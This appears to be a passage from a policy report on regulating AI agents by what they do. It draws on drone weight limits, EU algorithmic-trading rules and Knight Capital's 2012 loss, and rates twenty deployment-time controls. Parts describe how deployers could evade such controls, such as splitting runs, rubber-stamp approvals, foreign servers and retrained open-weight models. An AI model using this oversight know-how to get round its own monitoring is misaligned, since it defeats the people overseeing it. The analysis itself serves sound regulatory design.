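In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, and advertised the weight as a way to avoid some countries' rules. Japan's limit at the time was 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there. Its smaller battery cut the flight time from 30 minutes to about 18.

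Japan responded by lowering its limit to 100 grams in 2022. Britain did much the same in January 2026, when it began to require an online theory test for anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more. The EU had added a second trigger, which requires an operator to register a lighter drone too if it carries a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy. The United States kept 250 grams for hobbyists but requires anyone who flies commercially under Part 107 to register a drone of any weight.

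The weight limit worked as intended against injuries, even if the 249-gram drone looks like a loophole. The limit exists because heavier drones can injure people more seriously, and DJI responded by making a lighter one. A person struck by it is better off than someone struck by the 430-gram model DJI might have sold instead. The limit did nothing for privacy, because a light drone's camera can record just as much. The EU's camera test therefore addresses a problem that no weight limit could solve, however low.

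The same distinction applies to AI triggers. A firm that avoids a duty by taking away its agent's bank login removes some of the danger, while a firm that avoids it by splitting one run of 100 actions into two runs of 50 removes almost none.

A fixed limit can also discourage safety equipment. Propeller guards protect people's fingers, but fitting them to a 249-gram drone takes it over the limit. The longer-lasting battery that DJI sold for a later model, the Mini 3 Pro, did the same by raising the drone's weight to about 290 grams. An owner can swap the battery in a few seconds and take on a duty that the manufacturer had designed the drone to avoid, much as the kitchen-equipment firm would if it switched off payment approvals.

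### How European law defines automated trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has had an operation-based trigger since 2018. It defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer decides matters such as whether to place an order, its timing, its price or its quantity "with limited or no human intervention". Software that only passes orders to an exchange does not count.

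"Limited" could have been as hard to apply as "unsupervised" is for AI agents. But under a supplementary regulation, 2017/565, human intervention is limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of starting, generating, routing or executing an order. Nobody has to find out how carefully a trader was watching the screen. For the invoice agent, an equivalent rule would apply as soon as the software chose the supplier, the amount or the date, whether or not the owner clicked "yes" afterwards. Such a rule would be easy to apply, but it would cover nearly every agent on the market.

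*High-frequency trading* is a narrower class with three tests. The firm uses equipment built to cut delays, such as a computer in the exchange's own building. The system handles individual orders without a person. And it sends a high number of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations: on average at least two per second in one financial instrument, or at least four per second across all instruments on a trading venue. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, the lower figure comes to

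2 × 8.5 × 3,600 = 61,200 messages

A venue can count the rate without looking at the software. The rate does not measure danger, and a firm that averaged 1.9 messages per second in one share and traded little else would stay below the threshold. Missing such a firm has small consequences, because it still has all the duties of an algorithmic trader. The main effects of reaching the threshold are that the firm needs authorisation even if it trades only its own money, and must keep time-ordered records of every order and cancellation.

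### Testing, limits and the kill function

The duties on algorithmic traders are more concrete than anything yet written for AI agents. Most are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589.

1. Before using an algorithm, the firm tests it in an environment separate from the live market, and checks that it works properly with the venue's systems.
2. It then releases the algorithm under preset limits, for example on the number of instruments and the value of orders.
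3. While the algorithm runs, software blocks orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff monitor trading in real time, and automatic alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.
4. The firm keeps a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.
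5. Every year the firm reviews its systems, including a test with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

Another control closely resembles Osogami's proposed limit on an agent's actions. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a rule can therefore work in practice, at least for software that does one narrow job. The regulation lets each firm set its own number, which avoids having to find one figure for every strategy but allows a careless firm to choose a very high one.

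The kill function also works better in trading than it would for most agents. An unexecuted order is only an offer, and cancelling it usually leaves nothing half done. Once an order executes, the firm owns the shares and has to sell them, possibly at a loss. An agent's emails and payments are mostly like executed orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an October 2013 order.

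Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the switch on the eighth server turned on the old function. That function was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades:

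4,000,000 ÷ (45 × 60) ≈ 1,480 trades per second

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This turned on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, in force for about a year, already required any broker with access to an exchange to have checks to stop erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Exchange access triggered the rule, so it applied equally to orders from people and from software.

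Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router, so they could catch a customer's typing error but not a mistake the router made. All 212 orders were fine when they were checked, and Knight had no system for comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router, so trading continued until Knight held positions worth billions. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

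The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million. The trigger worked, since nobody doubted that the rule applied to Knight. But no choice of trigger can guarantee compliance, and the regulator discovered that Knight had failed to comply only after the money was lost. The later European limit on repeated runs fits this fault well. A limit of 100 small orders per customer order would have held Knight's router to at most 21,200 orders, provided that Knight had installed the limit at the router's exit and not at the entrance, where it had put its other checks.

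The software that nearly destroyed Knight was left over from nine years earlier and could do only one thing. It did harm because it had direct, high-speed access to the market, and its capability hardly mattered. This is one of the clearest real cases for operation-based triggers, although it offers little evidence about dangers such as help with weapons, where the harm does depend on the information the model can provide.

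### Which of these features AI agents share

These triggers were workable because regulators could find the operator, the activity passed through a point where somebody could check or stop it, and outsiders could observe the behaviour the law described. Drones and automated trading have these three features to different degrees, and the invoice agent has each of them to some extent.

| Feature | Drones | Automated trading | The invoice agent |
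|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable operator | Registration and Remote ID, if the owner complies | The exchange knows every member firm | The bank knows the account holder; someone who gets an email may not know who runs the agent |
| A point of control | Weak: permission is needed for some airspace, but nothing physically stops take-off | Strong: an exchange or broker can refuse an order | The bank can refuse a payment; nobody is in a similar position for email |
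| Observable behaviour | Weight, height, position and people below | Every message, with its exact time | Payments are visible; the reasons for them are not |

Rules on automated trading are easier to enforce than rules on drones, because a firm has to trade through an exchange or a broker, and the law can require that intermediary to do some of the checking. European trading venues, for example, must themselves be able to halt trading and cancel a member's orders. Drone flights don't have to go through an intermediary, so regulators depend more on manufacturers and on drones being visible and having to come down somewhere. A home-made drone without Remote ID can still take off.

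AI agents resemble trading systems when they act through a bank, an exchange or a large software platform, but they seem harder to regulate than drones when they run on a private computer and send messages or write code. An operation-based law could start with the first group. It might require a business to test an agent before connecting it to a bank account, limit what the agent can spend, and keep a way to stop it. These duties would come directly from the trading rules. The bank would know which customers they applied to, as long as the customer or the software disclosed that an agent was making the payments.

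A gatekeeper sees only its own part of an agent's work, though. The exchanges received all of Knight's orders and carried out most of them because each was valid by itself. A bank that received two instructions to pay £1,840 to the same approved supplier would probably carry out both, and only the firm could tell that the second was a mistake.

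## How operation-based rules could be evaded, and who would enforce them

A bank that sees only part of an agent's work will miss some honest mistakes, and a firm could exploit the same gap to avoid a legal duty. Suppose a law imposes a duty on any firm whose agent takes more than 100 actions without human approval. Closing the kitchen-equipment firm's quarterly accounts takes 420 actions, so the firm splits the job into five sessions of 84, each starting from the previous session's saved notes. Every session stays below the limit, although nobody checks any of the work.

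### Splitting a job into smaller ones

A law could address this by adding up the actions in linked sessions. It could treat two sessions as linked if the same firm runs both and one uses the other's results. The five sessions would then count as one run of 420 actions, and the work of ten sub-agents under one lead agent would also count as one run.

This test covers too much when an agent has a permanent memory. The firm's invoice agent reads its notes every time it opens an email, so all its sessions since installation would be linked. It would exceed 100 actions on its first morning and stay above the limit permanently. Lawmakers could restart the count whenever a person reviews the work, or link only sessions that serve the same goal. But a goal can be as narrow as "pay this invoice" or as broad as "pay our suppliers", and the firm would have a reason to define it narrowly.

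Adding up sessions also requires keeping records for long enough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. A developer could not reconstruct a year of linked sessions from such logs, and if a firm used two developers' models, each developer would have records of only some of the sessions. Only the deployer is sure to have the full count, and it has a reason to understate it.

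### Nominal approval and misleading labels

A firm could keep an approval step but have an employee click "yes" to everything. To test whether approval is real, an auditor could add ten wrong payments to a day's requests, with a safeguard to stop the money leaving. Someone who notices only half of all errors would miss all ten with a probability of

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

An employee who approved all ten requests would almost certainly not be reading them. However, a good result shows only that the employee paid attention that day, perhaps because they knew an auditor was coming. An easier test is to measure how quickly employees approve requests and how often they refuse them, but a low refusal rate may just mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

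Europe's rule for automated trading applies whether or not a person approves the system's decision afterwards. A similar rule for AI would remove firms' reason to fake human approval, but also their legal incentive to review decisions properly, since careful and careless firms would have the same duties.

A company might also try to evade the rules by calling its product an "assistant" that only suggests payments, while having each payment go out after ten seconds unless the user objects. A regulator can ignore the label and check whether the payment goes out when the user does nothing. If it does, the software is acting without approval. California's rules already take this approach to cars, after the disputes with Uber and Tesla over what counts as self-driving.

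How a product is actually run is harder to judge when customers choose the settings. If 9,000 customers require a person to approve each payment and 1,000 do not, the product is an assistant for most of them and an unsupervised agent for the rest. The regulator would have to either examine deployments one by one or burden the 9,000 careful customers by classifying the product according to its least supervised setting.

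### Foreign servers and private computers

A firm can move an agent abroad much more easily than it can move a factory. Ansari points out that a request may start in one country, go to a provider based in a second, and run in a data centre in a third, on chips from a company in a fourth. National rules bind a foreign provider only if it sells or operates in the country. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by placing the duty on the firm that uses the agent, wherever the servers are. If a foreign company ran the kitchen-equipment firm's payments, the kitchen-equipment firm would still have to meet the duty at home.

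This remedy requires someone the courts can reach, so it does little about an operator abroad whose agent defrauds local customers. Money laundering rules have the same weakness. Over thirty years, governments have extended those rules to more than 200 jurisdictions, reviewed one another's systems and built a network for sharing financial intelligence. Ansari expects rules on AI use to face the same kinds of evasion, with no comparable network to counter it.

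If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider counts the requests, keeps logs or can switch the agent off. Lawmakers can still make the owner responsible and require checks by the services the agent has to use. A private agent that pays bills would face such a check at the bank, but one that writes malicious software might not face any until the attack. Ansari's fallback is to control the chips, though Ansari earlier estimated that chips that securely count their operations are years from wide use. Duties on the developer before release therefore matter most for models that people can run privately.

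### Twenty controls on models in use

Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, classifies twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use, and Ansari believes it is the first to do so. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated how ready each was, using academic papers and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services.

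| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A major provider already runs technology that could support it | 15 | Usage counts, customer accounts, rate limits, limits on an agent's actions, off-switches |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of further work | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Needs research | Important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
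| Speculative | Only an idea so far | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The first rating, "deployable", means only that the commercial foundations exist, and a regulator may still be unable to rely on them. For example, Ansari gives this rating to reports of capability tests, although no provider offers a version that would reveal tampering.

A second rater independently scored a random seven of the twenty and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. Seven items are too few to give either figure much weight. The raters disagreed on cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls and on access to a model's written reasoning, and the second rater was one step less optimistic about both. Both are among the fifteen, so the second rater's scores would reduce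 that total to thirteen.

Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would withstand people who try to defeat it. The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of twenty, that Ansari considers adequate. "High" means that the people trying to defeat the mechanism have the resources of a state.

| Who is trying to defeat the controls | Low resources | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of somebody else's system | 13 | 6 | 3 |
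| The deployer that runs the system | 9 | 2 | 0 |

These results are discouraging for operation-based triggers, because they mostly place duties on deployers. The kitchen-equipment firm probably counts as low-resource, so nine mechanisms should work against it, including rate limits, off-switches and limits on an agent's actions. Only two mechanisms, signed tool calls and proof from secure hardware, work against a deployer with medium resources. None of the four providers yet offers the hardware proof through its model service. A state can avoid almost every control on the list by running a model on its own machines.

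Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. Ansari rates output filters as inadequate against someone with medium resources who does this, and rates limits on actions, isolated test environments and off-switches as becoming inadequate against someone with a state's resources. In these scores, Ansari assumes that the controls depend partly on the model, so a separate filter or an account suspension could still work if the person retraining the model did not also control the platform. The reliability check covered only the readiness ratings, so the scores against adversaries rest on Ansari's judgement.

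### Who sees enough to enforce a rule

Five kinds of organisation could help to enforce an operation-based rule, and each has different information.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to models on its own service | Limit or suspend an account | Often cannot see whether a person approves the results |
| Cloud provider | Who rents its computers, and how much they use | Refuse or suspend a customer | May not know what a customer's own software does |
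| Agent platform | Tools, permissions and approval settings | Block a tool or require approval | Customers can build their own scaffold |
| Bank or identity service | Payments or logins | Refuse them | May not be able to tell an agent from its owner |
| Deployer | Nearly the whole operation | Change any setting | Has a reason to hide failures |

Agent platforms are in the best position because they can both see the approval setting and enforce it. Ansari's ratings support this view. Ten of the twenty mechanisms are rated as central tools for platforms and marketplaces, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for voluntary agreements among companies. Limits on agents' actions are a central tool only for platforms. A national law might therefore work best by requiring platforms to offer and enforce such limits.

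That law would have to be specific, because companies build the same control in different ways. AWS sells an output filter that customers configure, and Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service that works only if the customer's software calls it. If the law only required companies to "offer output filtering", OpenAI's customers could leave the service unused.

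Cloud providers could check customers' identities, as banks do. This is fairly practical for training, where a few large customers book long jobs. It is harder for models in use, which receive huge numbers of small, automated requests. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider such checks incompatible with privacy rules. Identity checks also would not show whether a customer's agent runs unsupervised.

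A provider could instead look for unusual bursts of computation, but the invoice agent, with its 300 emails a day, would not stand out. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even misuse would always stand out, and find it more promising to combine signals. For example, if an automatic filter flagged possible work on a dangerous virus and the customer's computing also jumped, the provider could inspect a few selected logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. This method would suit a search for serious misuse better than routine enforcement of a rule about approvals. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether it would be legal or affordable.

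### Identity codes for agents

A bank cannot apply special rules to agents that log in with their owners' passwords. Goemans and colleagues list unique agent IDs among the ways to trace an agent's actions, citing *Infrastructure for AI Agents* by Chan and colleagues (2025). With an ID, the bank could tell that an agent had requested a payment and find out whom it was acting for.

Estonia has come close to putting this into law. On 12 November 2026, its cabinet approved a bill that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to the software acting for them (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). The government's statement on the original plan, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, said that owners should be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*,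 argues that the plan merely extends Estonia's existing systems for proving identity and delegating authority, and does not give agents legal rights, as some headlines suggested.

The original statement of the proposal covered agents acting for people or companies. By October, the draft let only individuals register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Under that draft, the kitchen-equipment firm could not register its invoice agent, and a person with ten agents could register only one.

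Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with a national ID card. Otherwise, anyone who gave it broad powers would weaken the security they already had.

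Registration also depends on honesty. The October draft made registration optional, according to Daily Baltic, so anyone who wanted to hide an agent could keep using a personal login. A legal requirement would help only if banks and other services could detect unregistered agents or refuse to deal with them. An ID shows whom an agent represents, but not whether that person approved a particular action. A law could require proof of both for payments, but the bank would then need a signed approval as well as a code.

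### How many firms a rule would cover

A compute threshold covers few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Ansari writes of "thousands" of organisations that build on or deploy the main providers' models, but gives no count. One of Anthropic's samples of Claude Code sessions included about 235,000 people. If one in ten of them sometimes ran the agent without approving its actions, a trigger based on unsupervised tool access could cover about 23,500 people in a sample from a single product. Many may share an employer, so the number of regulated firms would be lower, but still far above ten.

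Inspecting so many deployers would be expensive. Suppose a law covers 100,000 of them, an inspection takes three days, and an inspector works 220 days a year. To visit every deployer once a year, a regulator would need

100,000 × 3 ÷ 220 ≈ 1,364 inspectors

If the deployers instead declared their own compliance and the regulator checked 1% at random, 14 inspectors would be enough. But a dishonest firm would face only a 1% chance of inspection each year. If breaking the rule saved the firm £5,000 a year and it cared only about money, the fine would have to exceed £500,000 to deter it. Complaints and incident reports would increase the chance of catching the firm, so the fine could be lower in practice.

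A useful declaration would list facts an inspector can check quickly, such as which tools the agent can use, which actions need approval and who can stop it. European drone rules already accept a designer's declaration for some lower-risk flights.

Exemptions would further reduce the number of regulated firms. Exempting small firms is simple, but it would exempt the kitchen-equipment firm even if its agent had free access to the bank account. Exemptions based on what the agent can do would match the risk more closely, and could cover agents that only read public information or that work on a sealed copy of a firm's files. The law could also exempt agents below a spending limit if it counted linked payments together, so that firms couldn't stay under the limit by splitting a payment.

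Lawmakers could also start with the organisations that supply the deployers. Ansari cites a proposal by Williams and colleagues to use voluntary guidance and duties on model developers before regulating the firms that adapt their models. O'Keefe and Frazier propose delaying certain rules until AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. For example, a firm's duty to keep a log might begin once its scaffold could produce the log automatically. The delay would protect small firms from high costs, but their agents would not be subject to those rules in the meantime.

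### Which kind of evasion is easier to detect

A company that secretly trained a model above a compute threshold would be easier to catch than one that secretly switched off human approval of its AI system's actions. A large training run uses a lot of power and leaves bills and many witnesses. A company can switch approval off in seconds at no cost, then switch it back on before an inspection.

But a developer rarely needs to hide a large training run. It can stay below the threshold by distilling a larger model or using more computation when the model runs, and inspectors would find accurate records and no violation. Better training methods make this easier every year, and Ansari warns that the same trend would make it harder to find powerful systems in use by looking for heavy computation.

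Evading an operation-based rule is more likely to leave evidence of a breach than evading a capability-based one. For example, an approval log may show that an employee accepted 200 payments in four minutes, and the bank's records will show when the money left. An investigator can compare the two, although usually only after something has gone wrong. The evidence is weakest when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because the only log belongs to the person under investigation.

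Regulators can ignore avoidance that makes an agent safer. Drone makers, for example, built 249-gram models to stay under a 250-gram registration threshold, and lighter drones tend to do less damage in a crash. Regulators can then concentrate on operators who split one long run into short sessions or fake human approvals, because these tactics leave the agent with the same access as before.
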